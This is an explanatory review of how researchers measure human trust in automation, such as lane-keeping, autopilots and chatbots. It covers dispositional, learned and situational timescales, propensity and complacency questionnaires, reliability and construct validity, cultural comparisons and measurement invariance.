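# Measuring trust in automation at different timescales: surveys, patterns of use, reaction times and workload

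## What is trust in automation, and why measure it at three timescales?

Trust in automation is the attitude that an automated system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. Automation here means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an autopilot, a factory controller or a car's lane-keeping function. The review opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.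 Misuse is relying on automation beyond what it can do, and disuse is rejecting automation that would do the job. To prevent either, designers need a way to measure trust, which changes on several timescales at once.

A driver's new car has lane-keeping, which steers to hold the car between the lane markings. She has never used it, but she generally expects machines to work, as most people around her do, so she turns it on the first morning without much thought. After two weeks of commuting, she knows that it handles long motorway curves but fails on one worn stretch near her exit. Then, one evening, heavy rain blurs the markings just as a lorry pulls alongside. For perhaps ten seconds she trusts the system much less, and she takes over the steering until the lorry has gone. Her general expectation of machines took years to form and her knowledge of this car took two weeks, but the lapse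 in trust lasted only seconds. A questionnaire about technology in general, filled in later at home, would not detect that lapse.

*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues that tracked the learned part of trust as it formed. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a constant safe distance from the car ahead, read the relevant pages of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, rose steeply after the first session and was stable after the fifth. A single questionnaire at the end would have missed that rise. Stable trust was not necessarily well-founded, however. The drivers tended to forget limitations that they had read about but never met on the road, so their trust may have reflected how the system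 performed on that route more than what it could do in general.

### Attitude, willingness and behaviour

Lee and See borrowed a four-step sequence from the social psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen. Beliefs (the car has stayed in its lane in every bend so far) shape an attitude (it will get me home safely), the attitude shapes an intention (I will leave it on tonight), and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, while reliance, the share of available time for which a person keeps the automation engaged, is a behaviour. People who trust automation may still not use it. Lee and See describe one operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it, and another who finds that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance, however much they trust the automation.

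An older definition puts trust one step further along this chain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They were writing about managers and employees, and they restricted the definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. In their example, a farmer who plants a field takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. It is debatable whether a lane-keeping system counts as such a party. Automation researchers adopted the model anyway. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, suggest that this is partly because it clearly separates trust from its causes and results.

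How researchers define trust affects what they ask. The statement "The system will keep me in my lane" is close to the attitude that Lee and See call trust. "I would let it steer in heavy rain" expresses a willingness, and a driver's answer may also reflect how tired she is or how well she thinks she drives in the wet. Lee and See prefer the attitude for that reason, and most of the field now uses their definition.

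Perceived trustworthiness, a person's judgement of the other party, is also distinct from trust. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence (does the party wish me well?) and integrity (does it keep to principles I accept?). For machines, Lee and See substitute performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). These judgements are grounds for trust, but a driver can rate the system as competent and well designed and still be unwilling to depend on it, perhaps because she is slow to depend on anything. Kohn and colleagues point out that only one of the six components in the 1995 model is trust itself, although researchers often label measures of the other five "trust".

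Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, so assessing it requires measuring both. A trust rating of 8 out of 10 can't be judged too high or too low until someone has tested the system. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it can lead to misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, which can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two other properties. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between good and bad automation, so it is poor if the system gets much worse and trust barely changes. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the automation's capability, rather than its long-run average. The driver who took the wheel in the rain and gave it back afterwards showed high temporal specificity, which only a measure that works within seconds could have detected.

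### Trust as a latent variable

Trust is a latent variable, which means researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from people's answers to questions, their actions and signals from their bodies. Mayer and colleagues regarded trust as the most difficult part of their model to measure. They reasoned that behaviour shows people taking a risk, whereas trust is the willingness to take one, which only a survey or similar method could assess. They also insisted that the question name a task. "Do you trust your car?" is too vague, because a driver may trust her car to hold the lane on a motorway but not on a country road.

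Self-report also has a weakness, since it depends on people's ability to introspect and report accurately. Kohn and colleagues match each component of the 1995 model to suitable measures. Researchers estimate propensity to trust, a person's general tendency, with a self-report questionnaire before the person uses the system. For trust itself, the suitable measures are self-report or physiological signals, collected during or after use. In their scheme, behaviour measures risk-taking rather than the trust behind it.

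Researchers can still learn about trust from behaviour. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, treat reliance as a proxy for trust and report that the two generally rise and fall together, though the strength of the link varies widely between studies. People reflect when they rate their trust but act under the pressure of the moment, so we should expect ratings and behaviour to disagree somewhat even when both measures work well. Sensors on the skin or scalp could provide a continuous signal without interrupting the task, but their readings depend so heavily on what the person is doing that researchers must either annotate the recordings by hand or keep the task under tight laboratory control.

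### Dispositional, learned and situational trust

Researchers usually divide the variation in trust into three layers, following Hoff and Bashir's review of the experiments that came after Lee and See's paper.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, shaped by personality, beliefs and culture. It exists before the person first uses a system, and its influence fades with experience. A propensity-to-trust score should therefore predict a driver's trust in lane-keeping better on the first morning than on the thirtieth.

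Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of a particular system. It depends on which tasks the system fails at, as well as how often it fails. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and colleagues in which operators lost more trust when automation failed on easy tasks than on hard ones. People can therefore trust two systems differently even if both have the same automation reliability, meaning how often the automation performs correctly.

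Situational trust varies with current conditions, both external, such as rain or a difficult junction, and internal, such as the person's mental load or mood. A change in these conditions can shift trust even when the change has nothing to do with the automation.

Walker and colleagues object that the line between learned and situational trust is too blurred, so researchers use the terms interchangeably. They argue that learned trust develops through a series of situations. Each bend in which the car stays in its lane is an episode of situational trust, and the driver's general view of the system develops from these episodes. They prefer to separate expectations, which a person has before use, from calibration, which happens during use. Expectations include what they call initial learned trust, the opinion people form from manuals, news reports and friends. The drivers in the Beggiato study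 had some initial learned trust before driving because they had read the manual. A first-day trust score therefore mixes disposition with initial learned trust, and researchers who want disposition alone have to measure it separately.

A second difficulty with situational trust comes from the 1995 model. Mayer and colleagues treat perceived risk as separate from trust, and propose that a person compares the two and acts only if her trust is greater. On that view, the driver in the rain may have trusted her lane-keeping as much as before and taken the wheel because she perceived more risk. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, her situational trust fell. A record of her switch to manual control would look the same in either case. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would need a separate measure of how much risk the driver perceived at that moment.

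### From three layers to three timescales

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues turned the layers into a scheme for choosing measures. They assigned situational trust to a short timescale of seconds or minutes, learned trust to an intermediate one of hours or days, and dispositional trust to a long one of years or decades. They then listed variables experimenters could collect at each timescale. One is the reaction time to an off-nominal event, which is an event outside normal operation, such as an automation failure or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The review doesn't prescribe sampling rates, so the last column gives the usual practice for each kind of instrument.

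| Timescale | Variables | Instrument | Typical sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes (situational) | Workload, perceived risk, reaction times to off-nominal events, decisions to keep the automation on or switch to manual control | Timers and event logs, task scores, brief ratings; sometimes body sensors | At each event or decision; continuously with sensors |
| Hours to days (learned) | Reliance, performance | Patterns of observed behaviour, decision scores for a session | Once per trial or session |
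| Years to decades (dispositional) | Personality, general experiences, impressions, beliefs | Surveys with scaled responses | Usually once, before first use |

Hoff and Bashir sorted trust by its source, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues sort it by how fast it changes, so anything that shifts during the interaction can count as short-timescale. They also wanted every category to come with something measurable, which they thought the earlier scheme lacked. Their review covers several mathematical models built on terms such as "faith" and "dependability" that nobody had said how to measure.

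They caution that researchers can use surveys and observation at any timescale, and that the categories concern what a researcher measures more than how. A questionnaire item can be about machines in general or about the bend the driver has just taken. From a log of when the automation was on, a researcher can calculate reliance over a whole drive or find the moment of a single switch to manual control. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues themselves derive both a running and an "instant" version of reliance from the same kind of log. The table therefore doesn't restrict surveys to decades or logs to minutes.

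The scheme does help to spot mismatches between a model and its data. The review criticises a model by Monir Rabby and colleagues that includes the strength of people's prior beliefs about whether the automation will succeed, which forms over days or years. The model's data came from trials only seconds or minutes apart, and such data can hardly show these beliefs changing, however many trials there are.

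The opposite mismatch, using a single survey to measure trust that changed throughout the session, is probably more common. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) contrasts a questionnaire at the end of an experiment with the adjustments people make from one interaction to the next. Some experimenters repeat the questionnaire during the task, which helps, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues doubt that any number of repetitions would always catch a person's response to a sudden disturbance. Each repetition also interrupts the task.

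The boundaries between the timescales are loose. Beggiato's drivers learned over two months, which is longer than "days" and much shorter than "years". The review is also slightly inconsistent, placing reliance on the intermediate timescale when it sets out the scheme and on the short one when it sorts a family of decision models. Clock time may also be the wrong unit for learning. Walker and colleagues argue that experience is the number of distinct situations in which a person has seen the system perform, and that hours or kilometres are a poor substitute. By that standard, someone who has spent a hundred hours on one straight motorway is still a beginner. The middle row of the table is best used as a rough guide to when learned trust tends to change, with the variety of driving recorded alongside the hours.

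### Measurement reliability, construct validity and two kinds of difference

A measure's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Lee and See cite the Interpersonal Trust Scale, Julian Rotter's questionnaire about trust in other people. Its internal consistency, which reflects how well the answers to different items agree, was 0.76. Its test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions seven months apart, was 0.56. On both measures, 1 would be perfect agreement.

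The lower figure could mean that the scale is noisy or that people's trust really shifted in seven months, and some rough arithmetic suggests a bit of each. If 0.76 describes the noise in a single sitting, then even a trait that never changed would correlate at only about 0.76 across two sittings. Dividing 0.56 by 0.76 gives 0.74 as an estimate of how stable the underlying trait was. That is fairly stable, but short of fixed. (Internal consistency overlooks some noise, such as a bad mood on the day, so the true figure may be higher.)

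Test-retest reliability is meaningful only for something that should stay the same between tests. If the drivers in the Beggiato study had scored the same after the fifth drive as after the first, the questionnaire would have looked reliable but failed to measure the effect of what they had learned. The problem is worse for momentary trust, because the same ten seconds in the rain cannot be repeated.

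Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects what it is meant to measure. A measure can be repeatable and still lack construct validity. For example, a man with a sore shoulder might keep lane-keeping on for 80 per cent of every commute. His reliance score would hardly vary from week to week, but it would mostly reflect his shoulder pain rather than his trust in the system. Kohn and colleagues note that construct validity is hard to establish for any latent variable, since there is no direct reading of trust to check a measure against. Researchers instead check whether a score changes when trust should change, and stays the same when only something else, such as workload, has changed.

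Differences between people are easy to confuse with changes within one person, even though trust and reliance can be related in opposite ways in the two cases. Suppose one driver rates her trust at 8 out of 10 and uses the automation 40 per cent of the time, while another, who has a sore shoulder, rates his at 5 and uses it 80 per cent of the time. Between these drivers, more trust goes with less reliance. If a software update then raises each driver's rating by one point and use by ten percentage points, more trust goes with more reliance within each driver. A study that measured everyone only once would get the wrong answer about how a person's use changes when her trust rises.

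A propensity score taken once can show only how people differ from one another. Repeated ratings and logged decisions can show how a person changes, provided the researcher analyses them person by person. Mayer and colleagues made a similar distinction. They used propensity to explain why two people trust the same party differently, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity to explain why one person trusts some parties more than others. For the shorter timescales, the most important comparison is a third one, of one person's trust in the same system at different times.

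People also differ in how much their trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Lee and See cite several studies in which some participants' trust shifted substantially while others' hardly moved. If the average trust rating of ten drivers rises by one point, every driver's rating may have risen by one point, or two drivers' ratings may have risen by five and the rest stayed the same.

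## How do questionnaires assess personality, beliefs and culture?

Researchers measure propensity to trust by asking people how far they agree with general statements about machines. The score is easy to collect, but it is meant to represent a disposition that took years to form, and it also depends on the wording and language of the statements and on how the respondent tends to fill in forms.

### Building and scoring a trait scale

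Jessup and colleagues published the Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire in 2019. They adapted an existing questionnaire by replacing "technology" with "automated agents" in statements such as "Technology is reliable". Respondents rate each of the six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Suppose a driver gives 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 to five items that express trust, and 2 to an item that expresses doubt. Disagreeing with doubt counts as trust, so the researcher subtracts the 2 from 6 to get 4. The six scores add up to 23, and their mean, 3.83, is her score for propensity to trust. This score has no absolute meaning, because no threshold marks where trust becomes excessive, so it is useful mainly for ranking her against other people who answered the same items.

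Researchers then check whether the items belong together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. In its simplest form it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* used Jessup's six-item questionnaire in an online experiment with dermatologists and obtained an alpha of 0.8. That corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.4. Twelve items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.89, so a higher alpha may only mean a longer questionnaire. The paper's example item, "Technology is reliable", uses the older wording. Comparing propensity scores across studies requires knowing which version the respondents saw.

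Developing a short scale can involve a lot of selection. For *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024), researchers collected 609 items from 52 existing trust scales. They could sort only 315 of the items into categories that matched their definition of propensity. Many of the others were about causes or results of trust, such as enjoying a system. Their definition had four parts: general beliefs about the competence, benevolence and integrity of automated technology, and "trusting stance", a readiness to trust by default. Four experts rated how well each item fitted its part, and the team wrote new items to fill gaps. The resulting pool had 47 items.

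The team gave these items to an online British sample. They excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed, or gave identical answers throughout, leaving 669 of 815. Items that correlated below 0.30 with the rest probably measured something else, and items that correlated above 0.75 with another item were near-duplicates, so the team dropped both kinds. The final scale has 14 items, and a short form has six.

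The team also used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying variables could explain the correlations among items. One general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance the items shared, so the team recommends a single total score rather than four separate ones. Some participants answered again about a year later, and their scores were roughly as stable as published scores for the personality trait agreeableness, which is reasonable evidence that the scale measures a disposition rather than a passing mood.

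### Propensity, complacency and belief in near-perfect automation

The psychologist Stephanie Merritt's propensity scale also has six items. Respondents rate how much they agree, for example, that they trust machines by default or that they mostly distrust them. Answer formats for propensity vary. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, respondents answered six items about machines on a seven-point scale. A mean of 4 is neutral on that scale but indicates agreement on a five-point scale.

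Complacency-potential scales are meant to measure a related tendency, to monitor automation less closely than one should. Singh and colleagues published the original 16-item scale in 1993. Many of its items refer to particular machines, such as cash dispensers and video recorders, but most are about whether automated devices are safer or more dependable than people, so they are hard to distinguish from items about trust.

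*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) introduced ten new items that named no devices. Laboratory studies had found that people neglect automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, so several items described a busy person. When 475 online workers answered the old and new items, the new ones split into two scales. "Alleviating workload" measures willingness to hand tasks to automation, and "monitoring" measures the belief that watching automation is unnecessary. The two correlated at only 0.14, so people who are happy to delegate (in this report's sense, to engage automation on their own initiative) are not much more likely than others to think they can stop watching it.

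Another pair of scales measures the "perfect automation schema", which consists of "high expectations" (the belief that automated systems perform almost perfectly) and "all-or-none" beliefs (that automation either works completely or is broken). The idea came from experiments in which people who expected perfection lost more trust after an error. In earlier work by Merritt's group, all-or-none beliefs predicted this loss of trust, but high expectations did not.

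Merritt and colleagues also asked how often respondents would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. The table gives results from their sample. A negative correlation in the last column means that people with higher scores said they would monitor less.

| Scale | Example or content | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with propensity | Correlation with intended monitoring |
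|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | "For the most part, I distrust machines" (reversed) | 0.89 | – | −0.15 |
| Original complacency scale (12 items) | Particular devices are safer or more dependable than people | 0.74 | 0.54 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Alleviating workload | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" | 0.84 | 0.56 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Monitoring | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" | 0.77 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
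| High expectations | "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" | 0.69 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| All-or-none | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" | 0.64 | −0.04 | −0.09 (not significant) |

(At one point in their results, Merritt and colleagues describe the direction of the monitoring correlation the other way round, but their scoring of the items and their discussion both support the reading given here.)

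Propensity shared about 2 per cent of its variance (the square of the correlation) with intended monitoring, and the monitoring scale shared 14 per cent. After Merritt and colleagues accounted for all the older scales, the two new scales together explained a further 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the monitoring scale. A researcher who wants to predict who will stop watching an autopilot should therefore not rely on a general trust score.

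There are two reasons to be cautious about this correlation. The outcome was imagined behaviour, and people may well watch more carefully when a real aircraft is at stake. The monitoring scale and the outcome also both consist of statements about how much one would monitor, made in the same sitting, so some of the correlation probably reflects people giving consistent answers to similar questions.

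The perfect-automation scales have performed worse. In the 2019 sample, both had low internal consistency, and the two-part structure fitted the data poorly. The correlation between the two underlying beliefs was 0.60, whereas Merritt's group earlier found 0.05 in one sample and 0.38 in another. Average scores on both scales were below the midpoint of 3, so the typical respondent did not think automation was nearly perfect. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, describe the more recent evidence for the schema as contradictory.

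### What personality inventories add

Personality inventories contain no items about machines. Most automation researchers use either the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) or HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility and replaces neuroticism with emotionality, a somewhat different trait.

In the British study, people with a higher propensity to trust automated technology tended to be more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious. They also scored lower on the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. Emotionality was unrelated to propensity to trust technology. Propensity to trust technology correlated at 0.45 with propensity to trust other people, so the two overlap but are not the same trait.

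The participants then watched short videos of two robots and rated how trustworthy each one seemed and whether they would use it. They also imagined playing a game in which they could send part of £10 to a robot or a stranger. Adding propensity to trust technology to the six HEXACO traits explained a further 1 to 10 per cent of the variance in these outcomes, a modest gain equivalent to a unique correlation of between 0.1 and 0.3. In the game, propensity to trust technology predicted the money sent to the robot no better than propensity to trust people did. The imagined game may not have been realistic enough to separate the two propensities.

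Personality sometimes predicts trust beyond what propensity scores explain, as openness did for trust in a robot in *Decision-making with a Humanoid Robot Partner*. This is plausible, since a curious person may be willing to try a robot without believing that machines are generally dependable. However, single traits have not predicted trust consistently across studies, perhaps partly because the studies try to predict different aspects of trust.

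*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) examined how trust changed during a task, as well as its level. The 130 participants, aged about 23 on average, searched drone photographs for a human figure while keeping a drifting circle centred on a screen. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each of 100 trials. Its reliability was between 62 and 70 per cent, depending on the participant's group. After every trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it with a slider.

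Chung and Yang fitted a model to each person's ratings in which every success adds to trust and every failure subtracts from it. They then grouped people by their average trust and by how far their ratings departed from the model's predictions. Three groups emerged:

- 91 Bayesian decision makers had fairly high trust, which they adjusted gradually as evidence came in.
- 25 disbelievers had low trust throughout.
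- 14 oscillators had trust that swung widely and that the model predicted badly.

Before the task, all participants completed questionnaires covering 28 dimensions, including cultural values, mood, personality, decision-making style and attitudes to automation. The groups differed significantly on seven. Disbelievers expected less from automation, averaging 5.24 out of 7 on "performance expectancy", the belief that a system will improve one's work, compared with 5.73 for Bayesian decision makers. They also scored lower on "high expectations" and tended to be more neurotic. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (here meaning imagination and breadth of interests) and "masculinity", a cultural value concerning how different men's and women's roles should be. Propensity to trust differed only marginally, with means of 3.29 for Bayesian decision makers, 3.05 for disbelievers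 and 3.13 for oscillators.

The differences were fairly small. Group membership accounted for about 5 to 7 per cent of the variance (calculated from the published test statistics) in each of the seven dimensions. With 28 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two should be significant by chance. Seven were significant, so some of the differences are likely to be real. But the smallest p-value was 0.008, and a strict correction for 28 tests would require one below 0.002. It is hard to say which of the seven would replicate, especially for the oscillators, of whom there were only 14.

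Chung and Yang also trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on the seven dimensions, to predict each person's group. It was right for 70 per cent of people in a held-out test set. But 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, so labelling everybody a Bayesian decision maker would also be right 70 per cent of the time. Unlike that rule, the tree identified some disbelievers and oscillators, the people a designer would most want to find. However, Chung and Yang had chosen the seven dimensions using all 130 participants, including the test set, so the test was probably somewhat too favourable.

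### Cultural values and the individual

The most common way to quantify culture comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared countries on a small number of dimensions:

- Power distance is how far people accept unequal authority.
- Uncertainty avoidance is how threatened they feel by ambiguous situations.
- Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, is how loosely people are tied to their groups.
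- Masculinity covers competitiveness and the separation of gender roles.
- Long-term orientation is the weight that people put on future rewards.

Researchers have reasons to expect some personality traits, beliefs and cultural values to affect trust in automation. For example, people who accept unequal authority may check up on an authority less, and they may treat an automated system as an authority.

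Hofstede's country scores are averages, and it is a mistake to assign a country's average to an individual. Suppose two countries differ by 0.4 points in average collectivism on a five-point scale, and scores in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.63, the standard deviation among Chung and Yang's Bayesian decision makers. A randomly chosen person from the less collectivist country would then score higher than one from the more collectivist country about a third of the time. Assigning participants their country's average would rank those pairs in the wrong order.

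Relationships between country averages can also mislead researchers about individuals. More collectivist countries might have higher average trust in automation because their drivers happen to own newer cars, even if the more collectivist people within each country trust automation less. To learn about individuals, researchers have to measure each person's values, as Chung and Yang did.

An alternative to Hofstede's dimensions sorts cultures by what people base their self-worth on. In Dignity cultures, such as the United States, people judge themselves by their own standards. In Face cultures, such as Taiwan, self-worth depends more on harmony and one's place in a stable hierarchy. In Honor cultures, such as Turkey, it depends on reputation and the readiness to defend it. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, warn against treating people as prototypes of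 their culture, but also against ignoring culture and looking only at individual traits. In a planned study of about 100 Americans, they intend to ask each participant about norms (what people around them consider appropriate) instead of values (what matters to them personally), because they think norms guide behaviour more directly.

### Trust compared across countries

Shih-Yi Chien and colleagues have done some of the most systematic work on culture and trust in automation, comparing the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Earlier trust scales came mostly from American samples, so they first developed their own questionnaire in all three countries. People complete one nine-item scale once, to measure their propensity to trust automation, and another nine-item scale repeatedly, to measure their trust in a specific system. The team developed the first scale from 773 people's answers and the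 second from 1,673 sets of answers.

Chien, Lewis and colleagues used these scales in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, an experiment in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. The team varied the aid's reliability and the number of tasks participants had to do at once. These changes had broadly similar effects in all three countries, but initial trust and the size of some effects differed between countries, largely as the team had predicted from theories of culture. Culture appears to affect people's initial trust and how strongly they react more than it affects what makes them trust automation.

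Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, compared 120 people from each country as they worked with an automated path planner. They expected the groups to differ in how readily they trusted automation and how much they needed to see of its workings. They acknowledge a problem that affects most research of this kind. At the time, nobody had a validated way to measure how closely an individual followed a Dignity, Face or Honor culture, so they compared national groups of students. The three groups may also have differed in computer skills or experience with automation, so culture is only one possible cause of any difference between them.

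Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede’s cultural dimensions*, related individuals' trust to their cultural values and personality in the same three countries. Individual differences had significant effects on trust in all three, which is another reason not to infer a person's values from their nationality.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, after each had talked with a chatbot for about four minutes in their own language. They rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This scale doesn't measure trust,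 but people who see a chatbot as humanlike might trust it more.

The team tested that expectation with another 2,400 people in six countries. They made the chatbot more or less humanlike by changing its name, tone, reply speed and warmth, and measured trust with survey questions and a game played for real money. The most humanlike version raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points overall, but trust did not rise everywhere, and a design that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce it in another. The results for single countries are less certain because each version had only about 100 users per country. With so few users, a real effect of 0.39 points could easily fail to reach significance.

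### Measurement invariance

The gap between 3.98 and 3.29 could mean that people in the first six countries really found the chatbot more humanlike. It could also mean that they use rating scales differently. Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire works in the same way in every group, so that people with equal trust give equal answers on average, whichever group they belong to. The standard model of a single answer is

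item score = intercept + loading × trust + error

Trust is the latent variable here. The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when trust is zero. Error covers everything else, such as a mistake in answering or a passing mood, and averages out over many people.

Suppose that people in two countries have the same average trust, 3.5, and that an item has a loading of 0.7 in both. In country A the intercept is 1.0, so the average answer is 1.0 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 3.45. In country B people are more inclined to agree with statements in general, and the intercept is 1.5. The average answer there is 1.5 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 3.95, half a point higher than in country A although trust is equal.

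A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would conclude that trust was about 0.7 units (0.5 / 0.7) higher in country B. If all six items of a propensity scale had the same shift, the mean score would be half a point too high, which is a large error given that the standard deviation of Merritt's propensity scale was 0.65. If only one item had the shift, the mean score would be about 0.08 too high.

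Loadings can also differ between countries. If the loading were 0.7 in country A and 0.35 in country B, the same rise in trust would change the answers half as much in B, and people there would seem less responsive to improvements in the automation.

Researchers test for invariance in steps, fitting the model to data from both countries together. They first check that the same items belong together in each country, then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts. If the fit gets clearly worse at a step, that kind of equality doesn't hold. Equal loadings are enough to compare how strongly trust relates to something else in each country, but comparing average trust also requires equal intercepts. If only one or two items fail, researchers can let those items differ and base the comparison on the rest.

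A good alpha in each country doesn't show that average scores can be compared between countries, because adding half a point to everyone's answers in one country would raise its average but leave the correlations between items unchanged. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, studied a translated trust-in-automation scale among Chinese adults. Such work can show that a scale functions in Chinese, which is necessary for comparing Chinese and American averages, but the comparison also requires analysing both groups in one model.

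Experiments avoid part of the problem. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues subtract the average rating of one chatbot from that of another within the same country, which cancels out the intercept the two averages share. Their finding that humanlike design has different effects in different countries is therefore safer than a ranking of countries by average rating, though comparing the sizes of the effects still depends on equal loadings.

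### What else a trait score can reflect

A questionnaire item about "technology" could refer to a pacemaker or a video game. Chien, Semnani-Azad and colleagues, in *Towards the development of an Inter-Cultural Scale to Measure Trust in Automation*, tested how much this ambiguity matters by giving 110 trust items to 45 people, who could say that an item gave too little information to answer. The team classified 40 items as suitable only for a named system. When 65 other people answered the items, five factors explained 70 per cent of the variance for satellite navigation but 52 per cent for automation in general. People's answers seem to fit together better when everyone has the same machine in mind. But the sample was very small for a factor analysis of so many items, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

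Jessup and colleagues changed "technology" to "automated agents" for this reason. In a small experiment with a robot, the reworded questionnaire was more internally consistent than the original and better predicted both how trustworthy people found the robot and how much they bet on it. However, a questionnaire worded around one particular robot measures opinions about that robot, and may no longer measure much of a person's disposition to trust.

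Some items seem odd when applied to machines. In the British study, participants said they couldn't properly answer about 35 per cent of the items on the benevolence and integrity of technology, yet their answers to those items followed much the same pattern as their answers to the others. The researchers therefore kept such items, reasoning that people do make social judgements about machines, even if the questions seem strange to them on reflection.

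Response styles are habits of answering a certain way regardless of content. A person who tends to agree with everything may add half a point to each answer. If all six items on a scale express trust, her propensity score will be half a point too high. If three express trust and three express distrust, the errors cancel once the researcher reverses the scores on the distrust items. Scale builders therefore try to include both kinds. But negative items often work badly, perhaps because hurried respondents miss the "not". Merritt and colleagues had to drop the negative items from the perfect-automation scales, so habitual agreement could still inflate the remaining scores.

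A tendency to choose the ends of a scale might also explain part of the oscillators' profile. Someone with this response style would move a trust slider a long way after each trial and give more extreme answers about her personality. The oscillators' high intellect scores (4.23 out of 5) fit this explanation, but their masculinity scores (2.38) don't, because they were closer to the midpoint than the Bayesian decision makers' scores (1.81). Extreme answering therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it would be worth measuring in future studies.

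Translation can shift an item's intercept even when the translator makes no obvious mistake. If "I rely on automated agents" becomes something closer to "I am dependent on automated agents", fewer people will agree with it at the same level of trust. Researchers commonly have a second translator put the text back into the original language to catch such changes, but the back-translation can match the original even when the tone of the translated item differs.

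Technology also changes while a questionnaire's wording stays the same. In the original sample, the four parts of the 1993 complacency scale had alphas between 0.82 and 0.95. When Merritt and colleagues used it about 25 years later, three of the four alphas were below 0.40, and neither a four-part nor a one-part structure fitted the data. One likely reason is that items about devices such as video recorders were outdated. Merritt and colleagues also mention as possible reasons that the original sample had only 139 people and that they could obtain only 12 of the 16 items. General wording ages better, but people can still come to read it differently. A person who thought of cash machines when she read "automation" in 2005 may think of a chatbot now, so a change in average propensity over the years can reflect changes in what people picture as well as in their disposition.

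### How quickly does disposition stop mattering?

Propensity matters less as people gain experience of a system, as Kohn and colleagues also note, and Chung and Yang's model gives a rough idea of how fast. The model predicts trust as a weighted average of a person's starting trust and her experience of the detector. For the average Bayesian decision maker, starting trust has a weight of about 360. Each success adds 2.2 to the weight of experience, and each failure adds 1.9. After 100 trials with 66 successes, experience has a weight of about 210, so starting trust still has 360 / 570, or 63 per cent, of the total weight. At that rate, the two would have equal weight after around 170 trials. These figures are only a guide, because they use averages of parameters that varied between people, but they suggest that a half-hour experiment may be too short for starting expectations to fade much.

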